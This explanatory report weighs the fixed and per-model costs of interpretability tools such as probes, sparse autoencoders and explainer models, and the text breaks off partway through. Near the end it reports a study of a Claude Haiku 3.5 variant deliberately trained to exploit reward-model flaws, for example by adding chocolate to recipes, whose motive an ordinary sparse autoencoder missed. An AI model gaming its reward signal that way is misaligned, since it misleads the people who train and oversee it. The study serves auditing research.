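# Interpretability as a Fixed Cost or a Per-Model Cost

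## Fixed costs, per-model costs and the tools in question

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model while it works, rather than judging the model by its answers. It is needed because nobody writes the rules by which a language model composes a sentence. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, but it doesn't explain what those numbers do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the long-run aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* as a kind of brain scan. This checkup would have a high probability of catching a tendency to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to trick the model.

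For a checkup of this kind, researchers must build some tools again for every model, while others may be expensive to build once but cheap to reuse. Who will build a safety tool, who will use it, and what a regulator can demand all depend on which of its costs recur, so the first step is to separate fixed costs from per-model costs.

### Models, activations and audits

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers that each produce 3,072 numbers per token. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

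A base model is the result of the first and largest round of training. Training it further on narrower material produces a fine-tuned model, such as one that follows instructions or one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Outsiders can inspect and fine-tune these open-weight models, so one release can turn into many variants. If a developer keeps the parameters private, outsiders normally see only the model's text output and need the developer's cooperation to use any tool that requires activations.

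An audit is an examination of a model or its developer against stated claims or standards, by someone able to report problems. People use the word for two different jobs. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing means investigating whether a model is misaligned, that is, whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers outside assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Interpretability tools are directly relevant to examining a model, but they are relevant to assessing a company's practices mostly where the company makes claims about what its models are like inside. The usual alternative is a behavioural evaluation, a test that judges a model only by its outputs and actions.

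### Probes, sparse autoencoders and explainer models

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. To test whether a model registers that a text is toxic, an auditor runs toxic and harmless texts through it, records the activations, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the toxic texts. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted probes for nine properties, including toxicity and refusal, using just 100 positive and 100 negative texts for each. A probe takes little work to train, but it detects only the property its builder chose.

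A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such question in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, called the feature dictionary. Ideally, each feature matches one concept a person can recognise. Kim and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. One responds to cardinal numbers, and another to nationalities such as "Pakistani", "Swedish" and "Egyptian". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Training doesn't name the features, so a person, or more often another AI model, must look at the passages that activate each one most strongly, write a description and check it. This is called labelling, and it is a large job when there are millions of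 features.

An explainer model is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in plain language. In an example from Anthropic, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explainer's description of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, checked this by rewriting the description to be about a mouse, converting both descriptions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

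The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other, cut off at the layer being studied, learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The first copy earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This training produces an explainer for one layer of one model.

All these tools take activations as input, which ties them to a particular model. The open-weight model OLMo-2-7B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a probe with 3,072 weights does not fit it. Falcon3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both produce 3,072, so a probe for one would run on the other without an error. Its scores would be meaningless, however, because different laboratories trained the two models separately and there is no reason to expect the same information to be in the same positions.

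### Four levels of cost

The first level is developing a method, which the field only has to do once. Early researchers found that most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts. This slowed their work until Anthropic and others discovered that SAEs, an existing technique from signal processing, could separate the concepts. Later teams did not have to repeat that discovery. Anthropic has also published the training code for its explainer.

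The second level is building a tool for a particular model or family of models, which still has to be done once the method is known. For an SAE, this means training the dictionary and labelling it. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers typically repeat this work for every model. For Anthropic's explainer, it means reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on two copies of a language model, which costs more as the model gets larger.

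The third level is adapting an existing tool to each additional model or version. Kim and colleagues do this by fitting one pair of linear maps that carry the new model's activations into a shared space and back out. They leave the space and every tool in it unchanged.

The last cost is that of each reading. A probe computes one weighted sum, which takes almost no compute. An explainer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens of output. Anthropic calls this use impractical. Readings can also take human time, because a trained researcher still has to interpret the output of an SAE.

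A fixed cost is money or compute spent once, however many models the result later serves. A per-model cost recurs with each additional model, and a per-use cost recurs with each reading, question or test run. Method development is a fixed cost, fitting is a per-model cost, and readings are a per-use cost. Building a tool is a fixed cost if the tool is later used on other models, and a per-model cost if it is not.

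### The break-even number

Suppose that a separate tool costs *b* to build for each model. A shared tool costs *F* to build and then *a* for each model that someone attaches to it. For *N* models, separate tools cost *N·b* in total and the shared tool costs *F + N·a*. The two totals are equal when

*N = F / (b − a)*

This is the break-even number of models, above which the shared tool is cheaper. It exists only if *a* is smaller than *b*. If attaching a model costs as much as building a tool for it, the shared tool never recovers *F*, however many models use it.

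If *F* = 1,000, *b* = 100 and *a* = 5, in any unit of money or compute, the break-even number is 1,000 / 95, or about 10.5, so sharing gives a net saving from the eleventh model onward. If *a* rises to 90, the saving on each model shrinks from 95 to 10, and the break-even number rises to 100.

| Models | Separate tools | Shared tool, *a* = 5 | Shared tool, *a* = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,005 | 1,090 |
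| 8 | 800 | 1,040 | 1,720 |
| 11 | 1,100 | 1,055 | 1,990 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 5,500 |
| 101 | 10,100 | 1,505 | 10,090 |

Both shared columns have the same large fixed cost and differ in the small recurring cost. People who announce a reusable tool tend to talk about the fixed cost.

Per-use costs fit into the same formula. If a reading costs the same with either tool, that cost doesn't affect the comparison. If each reading with the shared tool costs 0.01 more, and an auditor takes 5,000 readings per model, that adds 50 to *a* and raises the break-even number from 10.5 to 22.

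It also matters whose models count towards *N*. If three developers have four models each, separate tools would cost them 1,200 in total, while a shared tool would cost 1,060. But a developer who builds the shared tool alone pays 1,020 to cover its own four models, compared with 400 for separate tools. None of the three has a reason to build the shared tool unless the others contribute or pay for access.

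Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, apply this arithmetic to measured machine time. Their tool, a close relative of the probe, scores how far the activations associated with refusing harmful requests have drifted between a known model and a variant of it. They compare its running time with that of a behavioural evaluation, in which the variant responds to harmful requests and another model judges the responses. For variants of Llama-3.1-8B, set-up took 455 seconds, each score about 90 seconds and each behavioural test 572 seconds. The break-even number is therefore just below one, so the tool is quicker even for a single variant, though only by about 27 seconds.

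Huang and colleagues state that the set-up figure excludes the manual choice of which layers to use and the behavioural tests of the original model and the seven variants used to calibrate the score. An auditor who didn't already have those results would have to run the eight tests first. At 572 seconds each, they would raise the fixed cost to roughly 5,035 seconds and the break-even number to 10.4, so the tool would start saving time at the eleventh variant instead of the first.

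### Depreciation

Depreciation is the loss of a tool's value as models change. It can happen gradually, as further training shifts a model's activations away from those the tool was built on, or all at once, when a developer replaces the base model. Huang and colleagues expect their measure to become less informative for models that implement refusal through a different mechanism, in which case someone would have to estimate it again.

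In the example above, suppose each shared tool lasts for only eight models before its owner has to build another. Over those eight models it costs 1,040, against 800 for separate tools. That is 130 per model, made up of 125 in fixed cost and 5 for attaching, where a separate tool would have cost 100. The break-even number is therefore also a minimum lifetime. A shared tool has to last for at least eleven models to cost less than separate tools, however many models eventually appear.

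When a tool becomes unreliable on a new version of a model, its output may still look normal. The probe still returns a score, and the dictionary still lists active features under their old labels. Somebody has to test the tool on each new version before trusting it, and that testing is a per-model cost included in *a*. If it adds 20 per model in the example, the break-even number rises from 10.5 to 13.3.

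### Why "fixed" is a claim about transfer

Whether an SAE or a probe is a fixed cost depends on whether it works across models, not on its design. A dictionary that works on two models is a fixed cost across them, but the same dictionary would be a per-model cost if it worked on only one. Calling the cost fixed is therefore a prediction about how similar the activations of different models are, and only an experiment can confirm it.

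Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment before they built their shared space. They fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of a reference model, and measured how often the mapped activation picked out the right passage among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, far from the 50% pass mark they had set. With this method, the cost of the shared tools can be spread only across the models that passed. The *N* in the formula should therefore count only compatible models, and a buyer may not know in advance whether next year's model will be compatible.

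Transfer can also depend on how much work goes into attaching the new model. Ognev and colleagues attached a Gemma model of about a billion parameters to a dictionary trained on three other models. When they fitted a new encoder and decoder to carry the model's activations into and out of the dictionary, it kept 98% of the reconstruction quality of an SAE built for that model alone. A simpler linear alignment kept 69%, so a low figure for *a* may just mean a worse tool.

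Part of a tool may transfer while the rest does not. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary with a learned gate that separates features shared by several models from those private to one. The private features need new work for each model. If that work cost 30% as much as a separate tool in the example, *a* would rise from 5 to 35, and sharing would be cheaper from the sixteenth model onward.

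## Training and labelling a feature dictionary for one model

A shared tool is only worth having if *b*, the cost of a separate tool for one model, is large. For an SAE, *b* is mainly the cost of the compute to train the dictionary and of labelling its features.

### From text to a dictionary

The builders start by running the model on a large body of text and recording its activations at one place in the network. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so this step takes more computation for larger models and longer texts. Storage grows with the number of tokens and the number of values recorded for each. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. For Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters, the activations of 8 billion tokens at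 a single place took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes).

The SAE then learns to rebuild these activations from a few features at a time. If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the SAE computes

*f = σ(W₁x + c₁)* and *x̂ = W₂f + c₂*

Here *f* holds one strength for each feature in the dictionary, and *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The function σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of *W₂* is the pattern of activations that one feature stands for, so the second formula adds up the patterns of the active features. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *c* to make the following loss as small as possible:

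*Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, the number of active features times a constant λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and no single feature would have to mean anything. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Nobody knows the best balance in advance, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different values of λ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* and kept only the *k* strongest features for each token, which lets the builder set the number of active features directly.

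Training an SAE takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and the SAE's two matrices grow with the dictionary's width (its number of features). A dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the model itself. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

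The team stored so much activation data to avoid running Gemma 2 9B again for every SAE. For each token, training this SAE takes about 5.6 billion operations, while running the model takes about 18 billion. Regenerating the activations for each SAE would therefore take about three times as much compute as training on them. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

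Some of the compute goes to waste because many features in a large dictionary stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest SAE. They also note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an Anthropic dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

An ordinary SAE covers one place in one layer, so the builders have to repeat the work for every other place they want to inspect.

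| Step | What drives the cost |
|---|---|
| Running the model | Tokens × model size |
| Storing activations | Tokens × numbers per token × places recorded |
| Training the SAEs | Tokens × numbers per token × dictionary width × number of SAEs |
| Labelling | Features × text shown for each × price of the labelling model |

### What a full suite costs

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 26 and 42 layers. They trained dictionaries of two widths at each place, which makes 68 × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs. Including versions with different sparsity, the release contains over 2,000. The dictionaries have more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes).

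Lieberum and colleagues report that training the Gemma Scope dictionaries took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, while Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 4.3 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B. 20% of the first number is 6.3 × 10²², and 15% of the second is 6.5 × 10²².

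Gemma Scope, a thorough set of dictionaries for two small models, took about a seventh of the compute used to train the larger model. Other model families still needed their own dictionaries. Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs that another team released in the same year for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, had to be trained separately.

Google DeepMind built a new suite of tools, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for its next generation of models. The suite covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, almost five times as much as for the first suite. The tools have over a trillion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in the first suite.

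The new suite also contains tools that span several layers. An ordinary SAE covers only one layer, so it can give an incomplete picture of a concept that the model spreads over many. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps to reproduce the computation of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate set of output weights for each of those layers. In a model with 62 layers, such as Gemma 3 27B, that would make 62 × 63 / 2 = 1,953 blocks of output weights, compared with 62 for a separate SAE at each layer.

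McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the parameters and computation of a cross-layer transcoder grow with the square of the number of layers. They brought the computation back to roughly linear growth with code that skips inactive features, but this did not reduce the number of parameters, which they had to split across many chips. Even Google DeepMind trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it trained a more limited tool that covers four layers.

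A single small dictionary costs far less. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One of their smallest runs trained 16,384 features on 128 million tokens, but needed activations for only 8 million distinct tokens. By the same rules of thumb, this run takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A rented processor that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in 28 minutes, which would cost about a dollar at $2 an hour. At the same rate, the compute for the first Gemma Scope would cost about $360,000.

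### What more compute buys

The dollar dictionary is of some use, since SAEs of this kind explained about 64% of the variance in the activations in Koriagin and colleagues' tests. The best result in the main experiment was 72%, from a dictionary with eight times as many features and ten times as much training.

Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4. They trained SAEs of many sizes on a layer near the end of the network and fitted a curve to the lowest error that each compute budget could achieve:

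*L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)*

*C* is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute. *L* is the reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation gives 1 and a perfect reconstruction gives 0. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible error, which no amount of compute can remove. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise that no dictionary can capture. The remaining error falls very slowly as *C* increases. Because it is proportional to *C^(−0.084)*, halving it requires multiplying *C* by 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800.

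| SAE compute as a fraction of GPT-4's | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| One thousandth | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Equal to GPT-4's | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The last two rows lie beyond the range that Gao and colleagues plotted, so they assume that the trend continues. If it does, a developer who starts at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute could halve the reducible error by using about 4% of GPT-4's compute. Halving the error again for one layer would take almost 150 times GPT-4's compute.

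For frontier models, this means a rough dictionary is affordable but a nearly complete one is not. The remaining error also matters more than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary therefore missed much of what distinguishes a frontier model from a weaker one.

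Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features fixed, a larger model needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error, and the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. Wider dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the dictionary width to the power 0.65. Since training compute is proportional to width times tokens, doubling the width multiplies the compute by about 2^1.65, or 3.1.

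Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using the law to guide spending. Builders want the features rather than the reconstruction, and a wider dictionary can reconstruct more accurately simply because it has more patterns to choose from. A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the feature an auditor is looking for.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), from Anthropic, also reports that the loss falls approximately as a power law of compute, and that the best number of features grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. As the budget grows, a builder should therefore put a larger share of it into extra features, each of which will need a label. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a newer law to 96 training runs on Llama-3.1-8B. Under this law, a dictionary with 32 active features per token explains at most 76% of the variance, even with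 unlimited features and training data.

### Cheaper ways to train

Koriagin and colleagues' main result is that an SAE can be trained with much less storage by replaying a smaller set of activations many times instead of using fresh ones throughout. They counted a set as large enough if the explained variance came within half a percentage point of the best result. The smallest set that met this standard was 8 to 64 times smaller than the full data. For a dictionary of 16,384 features and 1.28 billion training tokens, this reduced storage from 9.54 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop. A dictionary eight times as wide needed 1.19 tebibytes.

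The saving in compute is smaller, because the SAE still has to process every replayed token. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time, but they give a formula for the ideal case. With the usual rules of thumb for how much compute each operation takes, the formula implies that training the narrow dictionary on replayed activations takes about a ninth of the compute needed when generating fresh ones, and training the wide dictionary takes about half.

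Replay also risks missing rare features, which average scores cannot reveal. If a feature appears with probability *p* at each token, a set of *U* independent tokens will lack it with probability *(1 − p)^U*. If a feature appears on average once in 100 million tokens, a set of 20 million tokens has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, and replaying the set 64 times doesn't help. With 1.28 billion fresh tokens, the chance of missing it is close to zero. Such a feature contributes almost nothing to the explained variance, but an auditor may be looking for behaviour that a model rarely shows.

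Another way to reduce training is to start from an existing SAE. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer tools from trained single-layer SAEs, which shortened training, and they started the SAEs for chat models from those for the base models. They also trained a few finished SAEs for a short extra round, with a loss that includes how much the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This is meant to favour features that affect what the model does, without training on that objective from the beginning.

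Builders can also train one SAE on each group of neighbouring layers. Grouping 68 layers in fours would give 17 groups and cut the number of SAEs by three quarters. This works only to the extent that neighbouring layers represent the same concepts in the same way, which is the transfer problem again within a single model.

### What labels cost

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) label a feature by running the model on 10 million tokens of text and picking 40 short passages in which the feature is active. A language model then reads these passages and writes a description of the feature.

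A second step scores the description. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model checks whether they fit the description. Paulo and colleagues assume 100 passages per feature for each method. Scoring costs much more than writing the description because reading the passages takes far more tokens.

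Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, spend more on the description itself. Their system proposes a label, writes test sentences that should and should not activate the feature, runs them through the model and revises the label, up to four times. This takes 13 calls to a language model instead of one. The table combines their prices for GPT models with Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama and Claude.

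| Step | Labelling model | Per feature | Per 100,000 | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, one pass | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 | $20 | $200 |
| Generation, one pass | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $20 | $200 |
| Generation with tests and revisions | GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $610 | $6,100 |
| Generation with tests and revisions (projected) | GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $12,400 | $124,000 |
| Detection scoring | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0059 | $588 | $5,880 |
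| Fuzzing | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0068 | $676 | $6,760 |
| Detection scoring | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.055 | $5,500 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.062 | $6,200 | $62,000 |

With Llama, a million labels cost $200 to write and $12,640 to check by both methods. At those rates, writing and checking labels for the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $385,000, slightly more than the estimated $360,000 for training them. Writing the labels without checking them would cost only $6,000, but the builder wouldn't know which ones to trust.

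Actual costs can be higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used Paulo and colleagues' method with GPT-4.1, at a cost of about $50 for 540 features ($5 for generation and $45 for scoring). At that rate, a million features would cost about $93,000.

Specialised models are making the checks cheaper. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Detection scoring with Jev costs $58 per 100,000 features, a tenth of the estimate for Llama.

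It is less clear whether tests and revisions are worth 30 times the price of a one-pass label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if an original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to this chance level, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it. Individual cases are better evidence for the method. For example, one feature's original label mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responds to informal French.

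Labelling can also miss rare features. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features in one of Gemma Scope's wider dictionaries never activated in their sample of 10 million tokens, so they had no examples to show the labelling model. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%.

### When the labels are wrong

A wrong label can get a high score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" gets a high score from an older method that mostly rewards a label for covering the cases where the feature is active. But the feature does not activate on every "stop", so a monitoring system that relied on this label would be wrong about what the feature detects.

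Chen found a flaw in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their labels. In the stored tests for GPT-2, passages where the feature was active had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and inactive passages had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that uses only the number of marks, not the label. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule got 96.9% of the answers right, averaged over active and inactive passages. Language models given the labels got 83.8%.

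The language models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen evened out the number of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the Llama scorer's hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that the flaw had caused features or dictionaries to be ranked wrongly. Still, the finding is a reason not to read a score of 84% as an 84% chance that a label is correct.

Labels can also fail on text unlike the passages the labelling model saw. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting one into the other changes only the letters, so any difference in how a feature responds must come from the script. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. The test covered features that were active on both an English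 sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning.

These features missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English rewording. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. Karne treats the factor of four as an upper limit because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. This bias does not affect the comparison between the two scripts. A feature labelled "deception" may track deception well in English but poorly in a language that was rarer in the model's training data, and an auditor could not tell this from the label.

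Other labels are wrong even in English. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Sentences written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose these two cases to show the strengths of their own labelling method, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

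Labels can work on unfamiliar text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used labels derived from chat conversations to classify other texts. With an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was similar on three datasets with very different content. An auditor still has to check whether the labels hold for the texts at hand, which adds to the cost. Running both of Paulo and colleagues' checks in ten languages would raise the cost for a million features from $12,640 to about $126,000.

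People are too slow to replace the automatic methods. At one minute per feature, a million features would take a person about eight working years. There may also be little reason to have people write the labels, since Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama and Claude scored about as well as those from a human. Human judgement is more useful for checking the automatic scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels and compared their ratings with those scores. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement), and detection reached 0.59. The cheapest method, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the passages, costs about $50 per 100,000 features and reached only 0.32.

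Human checks also catch errors in the test material. Karne had native speakers review the paraphrases a language model had written. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian. Most corrections were small, but without the review, Karne could not have ruled out bad Serbian as the reason the features were failing. A review like this is practical because it covers only a few hundred sentences. It can show how reliable a set of labels is overall, but not which of a million labels are wrong.

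Some of the labelling work may be reusable, which would make part of its cost fixed. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model trained to write a label directly from the pattern of activations that a feature stands for, without reading example passages. The model also worked on dictionaries it had not seen in training, and on other language models after the researchers fitted a small adapter. But training it required a large set of good labels, which are expensive to produce. The researchers took theirs from Neuronpedia and filtered them. They then judged the new labels by how well they agreed with the filtered ones, so any error that survived the filter would count as correct.

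## Reusing tools on later versions of the same model

Developers usually fine-tune a base model into a chat model and then release updates, and users may shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Interpreting each version costs *b* if it needs new tools, but only *a* if the old ones still work.

### From base model to chat model

McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the finished base-model SAEs further on conversations. The user prompts came from public datasets, and the chat model wrote the replies, so the SAEs learned from text that the model produces. Starting from the base-model SAEs sped up training, and it lets researchers compare the base and chat SAEs directly.

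McDougall and colleagues base this shortcut on 2024 tests of three pairs of base and chat models. Researchers replaced each chat model's activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its base model. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model then predicted text almost as well as it did with an SAE of its own. The transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B, probably because its base and chat versions have unusually different parameters. The base SAEs also failed on a few very large activations (less than 1% of the total), mostly at the start of a text. For Mistral-7B, training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens solved this problem and made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

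That is 160 times less training, but training is the smaller part of the cost. The Mistral dictionary has about 131,000 features. The table uses the earlier rules of thumb for compute, at $2 an hour, and the earlier Llama prices for labels.

| | New SAE | Adapted SAE, all labels rechecked | Adapted SAE, 1,000 labels rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $93 | $1 | $1 |
| Writing labels | $26 | – | – |
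| Checking labels | $1,656 | $1,656 | $13 |
| Total | $1,775 | $1,657 | $14 |

Reuse saves 99% if checking a sample of the labels is enough, but only 7% if someone has to recheck them all. The 2024 tests do not show how much checking is needed, because they measured reconstruction and not whether the features had kept their meaning.

Another advantage of adapting the old dictionary is that the old labels still have features to refer to. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and found that fewer than 4% of the features in one SAE had a close match in another. These SAEs were small and trained on little text, so larger ones may agree better. Still, anyone who trains a new SAE for each version will probably have to label most of its features again, even if the model has hardly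 changed.

### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's parameters to zero to save memory and computation. The simplest method removes the smallest parameters. A more careful method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each parameter by the typical strength of its input and removes the parameters with the lowest products.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half of the parameters they targeted in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. Overall, the original SAEs did only slightly worse. On one measure of how well the reconstructions preserve Gemma's predictions, the original SAE did better, scoring 0.852 to the new one's 0.824. Removing a quarter of the original SAE's own parameters lowered its score to 0.821, about the same as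 the new SAE's.

Borobia and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's published SAEs to pruned Gemma models. They also measured each model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
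| | Smallest 50% | 0.077 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 904 |
| | Smallest 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing SAE dictionaries, at least at moderate pruning levels. Gemma 2 at 30% pruning is a better test of this than Gemma 3 at 50%, because Gemma 2's perplexity rose by only a fifth and the unexplained variance barely changed. At 50%, the SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, but the model's perplexity is 34,020, so it can hardly predict text. The 97.6% figure is the most impressive in the table, but it is poor evidence for reusing dictionaries because a dictionary can evidently reconstruct the activations of a broken model.

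Neither team tested quantization, another common way to shrink a model, which stores each parameter less precisely.

### What an average score can miss

Suppose fine-tuning adds a behaviour that affects a fraction *p* of tokens. On those tokens, it adds a new component to the activations, whose squared size is *r* times the average variance. If the old SAE misses this component completely, the unexplained variance rises by only

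*p · r*

With *p* = 1/10,000 and *r* = 0.5, the increase is 0.00005. For the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, this would raise the unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.01105, a change too small to notice.

If a later version of the model learns a new concept, an SAE trained on the earlier version has to spread it over several existing features or leave it in the reconstruction error. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) notes that many behaviours of interest arise during fine-tuning, and that earlier work had found concepts with no counterpart in the base model. It also shows that the method behind those findings can make a shared concept look new, so it is unclear how common new concepts are.

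Further training on the new version helps only if the training text brings out the new behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that score responses during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it. In an earlier experiment, AI agents had found the motive with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

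### Activation Oracles

Explainer models avoid the fixed list of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about that model's activations. They used three kinds of training task, all with answers that are known from the text behind the activations:

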